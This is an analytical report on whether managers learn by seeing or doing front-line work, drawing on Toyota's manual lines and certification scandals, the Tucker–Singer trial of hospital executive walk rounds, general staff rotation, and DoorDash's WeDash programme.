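Kawai also had a standing instruction to raise productivity by 2% every month, which would double it in three years. He can't have met this target consistently, because 50 years of such growth would multiply productivity by more than 100,000. But a plant under that much pressure would probably have found some savings anyway.

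A fairer comparison would be with a similar line that had the same engineers, time and cost target, but where people studied the machines without doing the work by hand. Another of Kawai's exercises suggests that such study can achieve a lot. In Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes*, Liker describes weekly meetings at Honsha where younger workers, who had known only automation, used pencil and paper to draw what happened inside the machines, looking for problems as they drew. Within a year, defects reportedly fell from 2,004 annually to almost zero.

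That figure also comes from the plant. If it is roughly right, though, people may get much of the benefit from having to explain a process in detail, whether or not they carry it out. Google's diagram exercise for new engineers relies on a similar effect.

The Honsha results show that a plant can make room for manual work and still become more efficient. The welding and shaft examples also show a believable route from doing a job to designing a better machine. It is still unknown how much of the improvement came from the manual work. The figures also don't show whether the manual work prevented skill decay, because nobody reports testing whether workers on these lines could diagnose a fault better than colleagues who only supervised machines.

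### What has become of the manual lines

Kawai became an executive fellow, apparently an advisory post, in January 2021, according to Toyota's *Mitsuru Kawai*. The company still describes manual work as the first step in automation, and some manual lines remain in operation, but it is unclear how many of the original 100 or so workspaces are left.

Toyota's Kamigo engine plant still has a simple manual line, which it opened in 2013 for workers it rehired after retirement age, according to Toyota Times' *The Kamigo Plant's Efforts to Connect History to the Next Generation* (2025). The plant now also uses the line to train technicians. People who assemble parts there go on to create automated machines that largely follow the order of the manual work, and the plant uses some of the line's devices on its main production line. The plant's manager, who proposed the manual line, now gives automation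 and digitalisation as keywords for Kamigo's future, according to Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* (2025).

Toyota now tries to pass workers' experience on to robots, as at its Takaoka plant. Workers there used to look up at each passing car body and stick patches over about 30 holes, which was tiring. Toyota Times' *A Workplace for All* (2025) describes a worker who had done this job and learned to train the robot that is taking it over. This follows Kawai's principle and spares people an unpleasant task. But the next person to train that robot may never have applied a patch, so Takaoka would need to keep some manual practice if patching holes is a skill worth preserving.

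Toyota's new president, Kenta Kon, has been less certain than Kawai about whether people will teach machines or learn from them. Kawai said in 2015 that existing machines couldn't train the next generation of machines. In an interview for Toyota Times' *Toyota's Mobility Company Transformation* (2026), Kon said that teaching robots requires skill, but that in some cases people will learn skills from AI. He said the company was still discussing how its plants would develop human abilities.

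The factory project that Takiue works on goes beyond preserving craft skills and aims to make work more comfortable, fulfilling and productive, partly because Japan's working-age population is shrinking. Employees still do some hands-on learning, such as taking apart a finished RAV4 sport utility vehicle to rethink its structure and how they build it. Toyota therefore still values hands-on practice in 2026, but no longer presents it mainly as a way of taking work back from robots.

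### Improper safety tests at Daihatsu and Toyota

While Kawai was reviving manual skills in the factories, people at Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, were breaking the rules on safety tests. The authorities must certify that each car model meets safety and environmental standards. Problems with Daihatsu's side-collision tests emerged in April and May 2023, and the company then appointed an outside committee to investigate.

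In December 2023, the committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 test categories, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). They affected 64 models and three engines, including 22 models that Toyota sold. Osaki reports in *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* that the oldest case dated from 1989. Daihatsu suspended shipments of all its models.

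In a January 2024 order to Daihatsu, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) said that the company's staff had improperly modified test vehicles, entered false information in test reports and manipulated data. Most of the cars seem to have been sound anyway. In an earlier notice, *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), the ministry counted 142 irregularities in applications for Japanese approval, and Daihatsu's own checks found that the vehicles met the standards in 141 of those cases.

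Toyota said it had not been aware of the state of Daihatsu's certification work. Toyota had been taking more models from other companies since 2013, and it regretted that developing them may have been a burden on Daihatsu. People who set goals run a similar risk of asking for something without knowing what it demands of those who carry it out. Toyota's demands can't be the whole explanation, though, because the practice began at least 24 years before 2013.

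Toyota then found problems in its own tests. In June 2024 it announced six cases involving seven models, including crash tests with the wrong impact angle or barrier weight. It later finished reviewing ten years of certification for its domestic models and reported no new cases. But on 31 July it announced eight more cases, which the ministry had found by inspecting Toyota's sites.

Toyota's list marks most of the eight as certified by overseas authorities, so a review of domestic models may not have covered them. But one concerned the Noah and Voxy minivans, which Toyota had certified in Japan. The inspectors had visited the site, but they also knew the regulations and had no launch date to meet, so their success can't be credited to the visit alone.

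In the July statement, Toyota blamed unclear rules, badly managed resources and staff who did not appreciate how important certification was. It also blamed management's "lack of understanding and involvement" in the certification process as a whole, although Toyota's managers are supposed to go and see the work for themselves.

### Whether the rule failed or nobody applied it

Toyota's account suggests that managers had not applied the rule to certification, or not often enough. In its first progress report to the ministry, in November 2024, Toyota said the affair had prompted managers to visit the genba more often. There they found that the company had not been taking necessary steps at the right time, including decisions about ageing equipment. Earlier visits probably could have revealed this too.

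However, this defence doesn't explain why managers went to the factories and neglected the test sites. A rule about going to see problems doesn't tell managers where to look when they know of none. An abnormality on a production line stops the machine and lights up a board, whereas a false entry in a test report removes the only sign of trouble. Models passed their tests and went on sale, and no wave of injuries drew attention to the cars.

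From 2007, Toyota tried to extend its factory system for detecting abnormalities to all departments. It found that it couldn't transfer the practices directly, mainly because office staff deal with information rather than physical objects.

A manager who visits only after a visible problem will miss problems that stay hidden. Some adaptive automation is also triggered by events and has the same weakness. Scheduled visits don't depend on someone noticing a problem first, but they take up managers' time even when nothing is wrong, and a large company has far more workplaces than its executives can visit regularly.

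Even frequent visits might not have uncovered the false reports, because an executive who doesn't know what the regulation requires can't tell that a crash test is being run at the wrong angle. Toyota admitted that its executives lacked this kind of knowledge about certification. It seems reasonable to expect someone who approves launch dates to understand the basic rules, though hands-on practice at crash testing would be an odd use of a president's time.

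People may also hide problems from visitors who have power over them. Hino, a truckmaker in the Toyota group, falsified emissions data for about 20 years. According to IET, its investigators blamed an environment in which engineers did not feel able to challenge their superiors. Engineers who don't feel able to tell their own boss that a target is impossible are unlikely to tell a visiting vice president.

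Toyoda gave his lecture in January 2024, less than a month after the Daihatsu findings. He told 200 managers that "knowledge of the genba trumps all" and repeated the question he had learned as a young employee, "Have you seen things for yourself?" There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but a leader can practice seeing for himself for decades and still not know what happens in workplaces he doesn't visit.

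So the rule was mostly not applied, partly because of a fault in the rule itself. It can help managers understand a problem they have noticed, but it is much less reliable for finding problems that other people have reason to hide.

### What Toyota changed

Toyota's main response was to apply the rule more widely. In February 2024 Toyoda started a joint effort to improve certification at Toyota, Daihatsu, Hino and Toyota Industries, another group company whose certification work was under scrutiny. Company presidents, veteran engineers and employees with only a few years' experience together diagrammed how materials and information moved through the process. In Toyota Times' *Toyota Announces Results of Investigation into Model Certification Applications* (2024), Toyoda described this work and promised to go to the genba himself and take responsibility for progress.

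The diagram covered planning, design and production preparation as well as the tests. According to Toyota Times' *Ongoing Certification Issues* (2024), the groups learned that applying to certify one model takes 1,300 pages of paperwork. They also found that schedule pressure built up on the certification staff, who were anxious about having to get a test right in one try.

This is the most useful example of what goal-setters can gain from looking at the work. The diagram points to decisions made earlier by other people, such as how many models to develop and when to launch them. Only managers can change those decisions, but a manager who saw only the test reports might have concluded that the testers needed more discipline. The account comes from Toyota's own publication, and Toyota has an interest in showing that the activities worked.

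In its August 2024 plan to prevent a recurrence, Toyota promised that managers would regularly inspect certification sites. It also gave its chief quality officer the power to stop a model from moving on to certification if the plan was in trouble. A legal supervisor would attend internal tests and check that staff followed the required conditions. The company would add staff and equipment, train managers in the regulations, and study ways to stop testers from rewriting test programs.

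The main weakness of executive visits is that they depend on the visitor noticing a problem, and these controls do not. An examiner who attends the tests and knows the regulations is more likely to catch a wrong impact angle than a president who comes by to talk. Visits are probably better for finding out why people were tempted to cut corners. Neither replaces the other, but a company that had to choose would do well to start with the examiner.

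Toyota (2025) reported that by September 2025 managers had met at the genba 45 times to discuss solutions to problems, and that 137 development projects were going through the new checks on how each stage affects certification. The company had also introduced a five-level qualification for people who carry out the tests, so it was trying to build skill among those doing the work as well as understanding among those directing it. Daihatsu opened a place where employees study the case, and it set aside a day each year to remember it (Toyota Times, *Daihatsu's Fresh Start*, 2025). That may help the employees' successors, who will not remember the case themselves.

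Toyota's figures count visits, meetings and projects, but they don't show whether managers now set more realistic schedules or staff report problems sooner. Because Toyota introduced the visits together with new examiners, extra staff and clearer rules, even a long period without irregularities wouldn't show that the visits had helped. Isolating the effect of executive visits requires a comparison group, which researchers have arranged in hospitals.

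## Hospital executives on the wards: a randomised trial

Hospital executives set goals for staff whose work most of them will never do, so they face much the same problem as Toyota's managers. Many make scheduled visits to front-line units, called executive rounds, to observe the work and ask about problems. In the mid-2000s two Harvard researchers, Anita Tucker and Sara Singer, chose hospitals at random to run a programme of these visits and compared them with hospitals that didn't. Nurses in the programme hospitals ended up slightly less positive about whether care was improving. The researchers measured staff opinions, not executives' knowledge or judgment, so the trial is only indirect evidence on whether visits help people set better goals.

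### How rounds reached hospitals

The idea of executives visiting hospital wards came from industry, where Hewlett-Packard's managers practised "management by walking around" and Toyota's went to see the work for themselves. *Patient Safety Policy in Long-Term Care* (Van Dusseldorp, Hamers and colleagues, 2014) traces the hospital version to 1999, when the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, introduced it. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports that at least 200 hospitals had used walk rounds, although nobody had yet published an evaluation of them.

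In the original format, a senior executive visits a ward, laboratory or emergency department for about an hour each week with the patient safety manager, a pharmacist and a few others. They talk to whichever staff are free, in an open area where colleagues can see them. The executive asks about recent near misses, whether people fear the consequences of reporting an error, and what managers could do to make the work safer. Someone records the answers without names. At the end, the executive asks everyone there to tell two colleagues about the visit.

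A round is supposed to teach the executive about the work and show staff that the executive cares about safety. Nearly all the research has looked at the effect on staff.

### How the trial worked

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, drew a random sample of 92 US acute-care hospitals, balanced by size and region. They randomly picked 24 to run the programme and used the other 68 as controls. In most earlier studies, hospitals had chosen to hold rounds, so their executives may have been unusually keen.

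Summaries of the trial give different numbers of hospitals because some dropped out. Twenty of the 24 finished the programme. Of the other four, one went out of business, one was bought by another organisation, and two had a large turnover of senior managers. The main analysis covers 56 work areas in 19 hospitals and excludes two areas that lacked financial data. Harvard School of Public Health's press release, *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm than good* (2014), gives the number of hospitals as 20. In the control group, 48 hospitals with 138 work areas completed both surveys.

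The programme began in January 2005 and ran for 18 months in operating rooms, intensive care units, emergency departments and general wards. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nurse, were each supposed to watch a different person or process in an area for 30 minutes to two hours. They also held a "safety forum", where a larger group of staff could raise concerns. Managers and staff then met to list the problems, decide what to do and assign responsibility. Managers were encouraged to tell staff what had resulted.

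This cycle took about three months, after which the executives moved on to another area. The pace was deliberately slower than in earlier programmes, which hospitals had found hard to keep up. A typical hospital completed one cycle in each of four areas. About 91% of the areas received at least one visit, and the average was 3.4 visits, but only half held a forum. On average, an area listed 19 problems and acted on 11.

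### What happened to nurses' ratings

Before and after the programme, nurses in both groups rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that the quality of the services they helped provide was the best it had ever been, that they were getting fewer complaints, and that patient safety and the overall quality of service at the hospital were improving.

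The average rating in the programme areas fell from 3.78 to 3.69, a change that was not statistically significant, while the control areas stayed at 3.8. After Tucker and Singer adjusted for low starting scores, hospital size and several other differences, the programme appeared to lower ratings by 0.17 points, or about 4.5%, which was statistically significant. The standard error was 0.08, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a drop of about a third of a point.

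The trial is therefore good evidence that a programme like this one does not greatly improve nurses' ratings. It is much weaker evidence that such a programme does harm, because the estimate nearly doubles with the adjustment and hospitals dropped out of both groups, although those that left had started with similar ratings to those that stayed.

A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean worse care. Nurses who have just helped to list 19 hazards may be more aware of them. The safety officer at one hospital thought the programme had this effect, and said that problems became "a bone of contention" when staff saw no solutions. Hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents, so the researchers couldn't use them to check whether care had changed. They later tried publicly reported clinical data, including deaths and readmissions, and found no significant relationship.

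### Why the programme may have disappointed nurses

Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits raised expectations that managers then failed to meet. In one emergency department, staff raised valid problems, such as long waits for laboratory results. The manager spent the entire forum having them rank the problems, leaving no time to discuss solutions, and the department solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. Nurses on a ward at another hospital said their medication room was too small for two people to work in at once. They and their managers agreed on a plan to move it to a larger space, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

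The researchers looked for this pattern across the trial by comparing areas that had handled their problems differently. *Going Through the Motions* (Tucker and Singer, 2010), an earlier paper on the same trial, made a similar comparison between whole hospitals. It used a different survey, which asked staff at all levels how well senior management understood and supported patient safety. The table shows both papers' main results, in points on a five-point scale.

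| What differed | Who was in the comparison | Randomised? | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the programme | 56 programme areas and 138 control areas | Yes | −0.17 |
| Easy problems made up 27 percentage points more of those solved | 24 areas in eight hospitals | No | +0.27 |
| Executives were responsible for 23 percentage points more of the problems | 58 areas in 20 hospitals | No | +0.18 |
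| The hospital listed about 64 more problems | Staff in 69 hospitals | No | −0.08 |
| The hospital acted on 36 percentage points more of its problems | Staff in 69 hospitals | No | +0.03 |

An "easy" problem was one the hospital could solve within 30 days. The 2013 paper gives the gains from easy problems and executive responsibility as 1.0 and 0.79 points, but those are regression coefficients, which measure a change from none of the problems to all of them. The smaller figures in the table match the differences the researchers describe.

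Randomisation supports only the estimate of the programme's overall effect. Tucker and Singer did not assign hospitals to solve easy problems or to put executives in charge, and they acknowledge that a trial of these approaches would be a stronger test. Areas that solved many easy problems may have had better managers or more spare time. Executives may also have taken responsibility more often where they already got on well with the staff. The researchers checked two other explanations by estimating what each solution cost and having ten outside nurses rate how thorough it was. Neither explanation accounted for the advantage of solving easy problems.

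The evidence that action made the difference is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The 2013 analysis found no clear relationship between the share of its problems that an area solved and its nurses' ratings. The 2010 analysis found only a tiny benefit from acting on more problems. The finding that solving the most important problems didn't help is also uncertain, because the areas that ranked their problems solved 88% of the top ones on average, which left few areas with unsolved important problems for comparison.

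The case studies are also difficult to interpret, because the same hospitals appear as both successes and failures. In the 2010 paper, a small rural hospital given the name Pondview is the main example of managers going through the motions. It acted on 91% of its problems, but often by correcting staff. When the chief nurse saw that a nurse had left a book of medication records open in a patient's room, the solution was to teach the nurse about privacy law. Staff ratings of management fell by 0.22. Yet in the 2013 paper, a Pondview ward is one of the five most improved areas in the trial. Another hospital, Randolph Regional, is among the most improved in the 2010 paper but has one of the five areas that declined most in the 2013 paper.

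Both accounts could be right, since the papers use different surveys and a ward can improve while the rest of the hospital gets worse. However, on average no more than about six nurses per area answered each survey, and the researchers surveyed different people the second time, at the hospitals' request. Much of the variation between areas may therefore be chance. The advice that managers shouldn't collect more problems than they can deal with is still sensible, but the trial didn't test it directly.

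### Why other studies found benefits

Thomas and colleagues had already run a smaller randomised trial at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston. Six executives visited 11 of its units three times each, about four weeks apart, while 12 other units served as controls. Afterwards, nurses' ratings of the safety climate (their attitudes to patient safety where they worked) were little different between the two groups, averaging 78.3 out of 100 in the visited units and 77.9 in the control units.

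The Houston researchers nonetheless concluded that rounds improve the attitudes of nurses who take part. Nurses in the visited units who remembered joining a round scored 81 on average, compared with 75 for nurses in the control units who had not joined one. But the trial randomised units, not individual nurses. Whether a nurse took part depended mainly on working the day shift, and some nurses were too busy or may have chosen not to come. The gap could easily reflect differences between the two groups that existed before the rounds began.

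Other controlled studies are similarly discouraging. Tucker and Singer cite one at a Veterans Affairs hospital, where the safety climate worsened on two units with rounds and improved or held steady on two without them. UK evaluators compared four hospitals in the Safer Patients Initiative, a wider programme that included rounds, with 18 others. According to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a literature review, only one of 11 changes in survey measures favoured the programme.

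The larger observational studies are much more positive. *High performing hospitals* reports that Schwendimann and colleagues surveyed 706 hospital units and found a better safety climate in those where at least 60% of staff said they had been on a round. *Association between culture of patient safety and burnout in pediatric hospitals* summarises a study of 31 US hospitals by Sexton and colleagues, which linked rounds followed by feedback to a better safety culture, more engaged staff and less burnout.

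One likely reason for the disagreement is that well-run hospitals both hold more rounds and have happier staff. People who think well of their managers may also be more likely to attend a round or remember it. Hospitals that persist with rounds are also unusual. Allan Frankel, who developed the method, and his colleagues studied seven hospitals, only two of which kept their programme going for three years. They reported improvement at those two and gave no results for the other five.

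Rounds may need to reach more people than they did in the trials. In Houston, only about a third of the nurses in the visited units who answered the survey said they had taken part. In Tucker and Singer's trial, a nurse who was off duty on the day of a visit might never have met an executive. If rounds help only the staff who attend them, an average over the whole unit would mostly hide the benefit. The trials can't rule this out, though testing it would take a lot more executive time.

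Sexton's team found better results where staff heard what had come of a round, but Tucker and Singer found that front-line workers rated management lower in hospitals that reported giving more feedback. The content of the feedback may explain the difference. At some hospitals in the trial, it consisted of reminding staff to follow procedures. Singer (2018), in *Successfully implementing Safety WalkRounds*, suggests that feedback is probably a sign of well-run rounds and not what makes them work, and warns that executives who merely add it to a superficial visit could make matters worse.

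Singer and Tucker reviewed 43 papers and found that the most rigorous studies showed little or no improvement, according to Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*. Evidence about patients is even scarcer. Only one of the twelve studies reviewed in Foster and Mazur's *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes* (2023) assessed clinical outcomes, according to AONL's *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*.

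### What the executives learned

The staff survey that Tucker and Singer reported in their 2010 paper comes closest to measuring executives' knowledge. Two of six items covered whether senior management had "a clear picture of the risks associated with patient care" and a good idea of the mistakes that actually occurred, but the researchers reported only the combined score for all six. Among front-line workers, that score fell by 0.05 points in the programme hospitals and by 0.06 in the controls, so 18 months of visits made no visible difference. But workers can only guess at what an executive knows, and they could fail to notice that one had learned a lot on a ward or be impressed by one who had learned nothing.

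The senior managers' own answers may be more revealing. In hospitals that listed more problems, staff rated management lower, and senior managers' ratings dropped more than front-line workers' did. Tucker and Singer had predicted this because they thought workers already knew about the problems while managers were finding out. If that explanation is correct, some managers learned how much they had been missing. However, the comparison was not randomised, and the senior managers included every department head, many of whom may never have gone on a round.

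Individual executives drew very different lessons from their visits. The chief operating officer at the hospital with the cramped medication room said the cramped space seemed "a little thing" until you saw the nurses at work. At another hospital, obstetrics staff were answering about 100 personal calls for patients a day and asked for them to go straight to patients' rooms. Someone called this an easy fix, but the chief medical officer found that it wasn't. Both lessons would help a person set realistic goals.

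The chief executive of a third hospital, called Birdsong in the 2010 paper, had never had such conversations with staff before. The executive had assumed that people knew what they were doing, and found it "a great comfort" when the visits confirmed this. Birdsong acted on 5% of the 55 problems its staff had listed, and it also used the visits to rehearse staff for a coming inspection. The visits apparently made the executive more confident, with little reason to be.

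What staff choose to mention may also mislead executives. Singer told Relias Media that staff usually bring up equipment and infrastructure, and rarely the communication failures that experts consider central to patient safety. An executive who relied on rounds might therefore buy new monitors and overlook a more dangerous problem. Better questions might help. The Houston executives asked whether the hospital had harmed any patients recently, and heard about poorly supervised junior doctors as well as faulty bed wheels.

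Rotteau, Shojania and Webster (2014), in *'I think we should just listen and get out'*, interviewed 11 senior leaders and 33 front-line staff at two teaching hospitals with established programmes of executive rounds. Some leaders went on rounds to be seen rather than to learn, and some believed they understood safety better than the staff did. Staff who think they are being inspected also have good reason to hide problems. Martin, Ozieranski and colleagues, in *Walkrounds in practice*, drew on 82 interviews in the English health service and found that rounds could turn into surveillance and give executives unreliable insights.

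Tucker and Singer could have measured executives' learning fairly easily. They could have asked executives which of the 1,732 problems recorded at the programme hospitals they already knew about. They could also have asked executives in both groups to name the main hazards on a ward, then compared their answers with those of the ward's staff. The researchers decided not to request more data from managers because they worried that the programme was already a burden.

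A Dutch study set out to examine how rounds affect executives. Van Dusseldorp and colleagues recruited 13 long-term care organisations, including nursing homes and mental health institutions, and introduced monthly rounds in six of them for a year. They planned to interview and survey board members and study reports of board meetings, both before and after the rounds. The interviews and questionnaires covered how much board members knew about quality and safety reports. They also planned to record whether new safety measures arose from "soft signals" that executives picked up on rounds, such as conflict or discontent among staff.

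This design could show whether visits change what boards discuss and decide, which is much closer to judgment about goals than a survey of nurses. But the researchers did not assign organisations to the two groups at random, and a board can know what a safety report contains without understanding the work behind it. The published results, in van Dusseldorp, de Waal and Hamers's *Feasibility and added value of Executive WalkRounds in long term care organizations* (2016), are about how boards valued rounds as a leadership tool. Executives can value a visit that taught them very little, as Birdsong's chief executive seems to have done.

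## Managers rotated through front-line jobs

The hospital executives in Tucker and Singer's trial watched nurses work but did no nursing. Other organisations make planners and managers do front-line work themselves. An army may rotate officers between planning and field posts, with a year or more in each. A company may require office staff to do a few hours of front-line work each year. Some leaders also keep practising their profession while they run an organisation, like a surgeon who heads a hospital and still operates.

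These arrangements differ, though people often use evidence about one to support another. Someone who runs a unit for a year has time to live with the results of their own decisions, unlike someone who spends an afternoon making deliveries. A hospital chief who trained as a doctor may not have treated a patient for twenty years. Most of the people involved are goal-setters, so the evidence applies to goal-setters more directly than research on pilots does. However, researchers have measured sales, profits and hospital rankings, not the leaders' own skill, knowledge or judgment.

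### Staff officers who go back to the troops

The best-known rotation scheme comes from the Prussian general staff, the officers who planned the army's wars. According to Willamette University's *The Case of the Prussian General Staff*, 120 young officers a year won places at the war academy under Helmuth von Moltke, who took charge of the staff in 1857. About 40 finished the course, and Moltke picked the best 12. They spent several years at his headquarters, served with a regiment, and then alternated between the two. By the late nineteenth century, a captain typically worked on the staff for four or five years before going to a regiment, and had to be selected again to return.

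Rotation gave planners recent knowledge of what a regiment could do. It also gave the army many field commanders who had learned to plan the way headquarters did, so Moltke could leave more decisions to them. The second benefit was probably at least as valuable, but it has little to do with keeping planners in touch with the work.

Other countries copied the Prussian system after Moltke's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. The victories are weak evidence for rotation, because Prussia combined it with harsh selection, years of training, careful railway planning and standardised divisions.

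In *Training and Development of German General Staff Officers*, Westphal (1948) says that the later German army used rotation to stop general staff officers from becoming estranged from the troops during long periods of desk work. Westphal was a former general staff officer writing for the US Army's historians. In the years before the Second World War, each officer commanded a company for one year and a battalion or regiment for two. Westphal thought this was obviously too short, but the army was expanding so fast that it couldn't spare officers for longer.

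During the war the army kept trying to exchange officers between the staff and the front, but Westphal calls the results entirely unsatisfactory. Officers in the central offices were the most likely to lose touch with the front, and their absence was also felt the most. Any organisation that rotates its planners is likely to have this problem, since the people most absorbed in planning are often the hardest to replace.

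Westphal generally defends the general staff, so his criticisms of it are more credible than his praise. He concedes that its officers underestimated strategic air warfare, saw things too much from the army's point of view and took too little interest in politics. He blames these faults on narrow training, but time with a regiment would have done little to correct them. Commanding a company teaches an officer what a company can do, which helps in setting feasible goals, but it teaches much less about which goals are worth pursuing.

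West Germany's postwar army kept the principle. Millotat (1991), in *The Prussian-German General Staff System and Its Impact*, says officers had to command a company for two years before they could train for the general staff. Afterwards they often returned to command posts to stay familiar with the everyday problems of units. Neither Millotat nor Westphal compares officers who rotated with officers who stayed in staff posts.

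### Field posts without much contact

A field post doesn't guarantee contact with the work. According to HistoryNet, US Army officers in Vietnam served for a year but commanded troops for only six months. It quotes one officer's guess that the army wanted to expose all its leaders to the war.

*Maneuver Company Commanders and Their Battalion Commanders in Vietnam* (Corcoran, 1989) draws on interviews with 72 officers who had commanded companies there. Sixty percent condemned their battalion commanders' leadership. Some complained of superiors who had not been with soldiers for years and who directed the fighting from helicopters, rarely landing to see it. One said that his battalion commander told him to report more enemy dead than his company had counted. By these accounts, many battalion commanders learned little about what they were asking of people on the ground, even though they had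 left their desks.

Corcoran had commanded a company in Vietnam and had similar complaints about his own superiors. The interviews took place 10 to 18 years after the events and don't compare these units with ones whose commanders stayed longer, so they can't show that short tours caused the problem. But a six-month limit would plausibly make it worse, because a commander who needs two or three months to learn the job has only three or four left to use what he has learned.

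### DoorDash's compulsory deliveries

DoorDash, the US food-delivery company, makes its office staff deliver orders through a programme called WeDash. *Your next DoorDash delivery could be brought to you by its billionaire* (Durbin and Chea, 2023) reports that thousands of salaried employees in the US, Canada and Australia had to complete at least four deliveries a year, and that the company strongly encouraged them to deliver monthly. They could deliver during working hours and keep the money. Employees unable to drive could visit restaurants or work in the call centre instead.

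Sources disagree about whether the programme began in 2013 or 2015. DoorDash paused it during the pandemic. Fox Business' *DoorDash to reinstate program requiring all employees, including CEO, to make deliveries* reported that it would return in January 2022 and require a delivery every month, so the company either relaxed the rule later or never enforced it that strictly.

The announcement led to an argument on Blind, an app where employees post anonymously. The Independent reports that one employee objected because the job description hadn't mentioned deliveries and because the company would track them in performance reviews. SFist reports other complaints, including that making deliveries might violate employees' car insurance terms or lead to bike injuries. Most of the replies SFist could see were supportive, though people who post on Blind may not be typical of DoorDash's staff.

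The objection about insurance and injury seems the strongest, because the company gets most of the benefit while the employee bears some of the risk. Tracking deliveries in performance reviews ensures that people make them, but it may encourage them to pick four easy ones and pay little attention. One employee suggested pairing drivers with engineers and product managers. That would remove some of the risk and let engineers question someone who does the job every day, but the engineers wouldn't struggle with the app themselves.

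DoorDash's founders made all the deliveries when they started the company as students. One of them, Andy Fang, still delivered for at least an hour a month in 2023, when he was chief technology officer. On one trip the app sent him to the wrong address for a restaurant, and he promised to find out why. When he scheduled a California delivery session from the East Coast, the app set it three hours off, and he had the bug fixed. Durbin and Chea also report that employees' feedback from WeDash led to a feature that lets drivers pick up orders on the way to where they want to work.

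These are believable examples of people learning about a process by doing it. But DoorDash's drivers delivered 1.7 billion orders in 2022, so some of them had almost certainly run into the same bugs. The company could have found the wrong address from their complaints or from location data. Unlike the drivers, Fang had the authority to get a problem fixed as soon as he noticed it. If drivers' reports usually go unread, reading them would be a faster way to find these problems than having an executive make deliveries.

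Watching the work can lead to similar discoveries. *See for Yourself*, in strategy+business, describes an Amazon analyst who was working on a computer-generated route for warehouse workers to collect items. While on site, the analyst noticed that experienced workers had found better routes of their own.

Fang earned $15.50 in 51 minutes on the trip to the wrong address, or about $18 an hour, close to what DoorDash drivers in San Francisco typically made. He experienced the app's faults much as a driver would, but as a billionaire who could stop whenever he liked, he didn't have to worry about earning enough. He acknowledged that he could understand only so much this way, and said he also consulted a council of drivers.

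At the time, DoorDash was opposing a minimum pay rate in New York City that could nearly triple the average earnings of app-based delivery workers. Its executives may have had good reasons, such as the effect on prices and orders. But they and the rule's supporters disagreed at least partly about whose interests should come first, and the executives wouldn't have resolved that by making more deliveries themselves.

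Other companies have less demanding programmes. In 2023 the chief executive of Starbucks worked half a day a month in a store, and the heads of Uber and Lyft occasionally drove passengers. Amazon required some managers to shadow operations workers for a week, which is closer to observing the job than to doing it.

Denise Rousseau, a professor of organisational behaviour, told Durbin and Chea that leaders who spend their own time on the work show employees that they care about it. That could be a benefit even if the leaders learn nothing. It also gives companies a reason to keep such programmes without checking whether they teach anything. DoorDash mentions WeDash on a web page that answers criticism of how it treats drivers.

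DoorDash hasn't published any test of whether WeDash improves decisions, but it could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning some product teams to deliver every month and others once a year. Drivers could then rate the changes each team chose to work on, without knowing how often that team delivered.

### What chief executives do with their week

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, by Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, is the largest study of how leaders spend their time, and it seems at first to be evidence against leaders spending time on the shop floor. It recorded one week of activity for 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the UK and the US. Researchers phoned each executive or their assistant every day and noted every activity longer than 15 minutes, including who took part and whether it was a meeting, a plant visit or something else.

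An algorithm then looked for activities that tended to occur together and found two patterns. Chief executives in the "manager" pattern visited plants more, spent more time with production staff and suppliers, and met people one at a time. Those in the "leader" pattern spent more time with other senior executives and in larger meetings that brought together several departments. Most people mixed the two, so the researchers gave each an index θ between 0 (pure manager) and 1 (pure leader), defined by

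probability of an activity = (1 − θ) × its probability in the manager pattern + θ × its probability in the leader pattern.

The average index was 0.36, so the typical chief executive was closer to the manager pattern. Among firms with similar labour and capital, those whose chief executive scored one standard deviation higher (about a third of the scale) had about 7% more sales.

Better firms might need or attract leaders. To check this, Bandiera and colleagues looked at about 200 firms with accounts from before and after the current chief executive's appointment. Earlier productivity trends did not predict which type of chief executive a firm would hire. After the appointment, productivity rose more at firms that chose leaders, but only from about the third year. This makes it more likely that the chief executive had some effect, though boards may have chosen leaders because they expected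 changes that the researchers couldn't observe. People who act like leaders may also have other qualities that help.

At firms with strongly manager-like chief executives, productivity stayed about the same after the appointment, while it rose by roughly 12% at firms near the top of the index. The researchers' model suggests that some firms are better off with a manager, and that the average difference arises because there are more managers than firms that need them. The researchers estimate that 17% of firms have the wrong type of chief executive, and they warn against concluding that every chief executive should behave like a leader.

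The study is even weaker evidence about occasional front-line work. A chief executive whose diary lists a plant visit may have gone to check on output or meet a supplier, not to do production work. In the study, the separate features of the index also correlate with performance, but visits still take time that could go to coordinating departments. That is a reason for the head of a large, complex firm not to spend much of every week on the factory floor, but not a reason to avoid making four deliveries a year, which would rarely show up in a one-week diary.

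### Leaders who know the work

Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, asked whether the best US hospitals are more likely to have doctors in charge. She took the top 100 hospitals for each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart care from a magazine ranking and looked up each chief executive's background. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of the digestive hospitals and 37 of the heart hospitals, although they ran only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals nationwide.

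Within each list, hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The number of beds did not explain the difference. In cancer care, scores varied about four times as much among hospitals led by doctors as among the others, so a few outstanding hospitals may account for much of the gap in averages. But the pattern also held when Goodall used ranks instead of scores, and when she excluded hospitals that appeared in more than one list.

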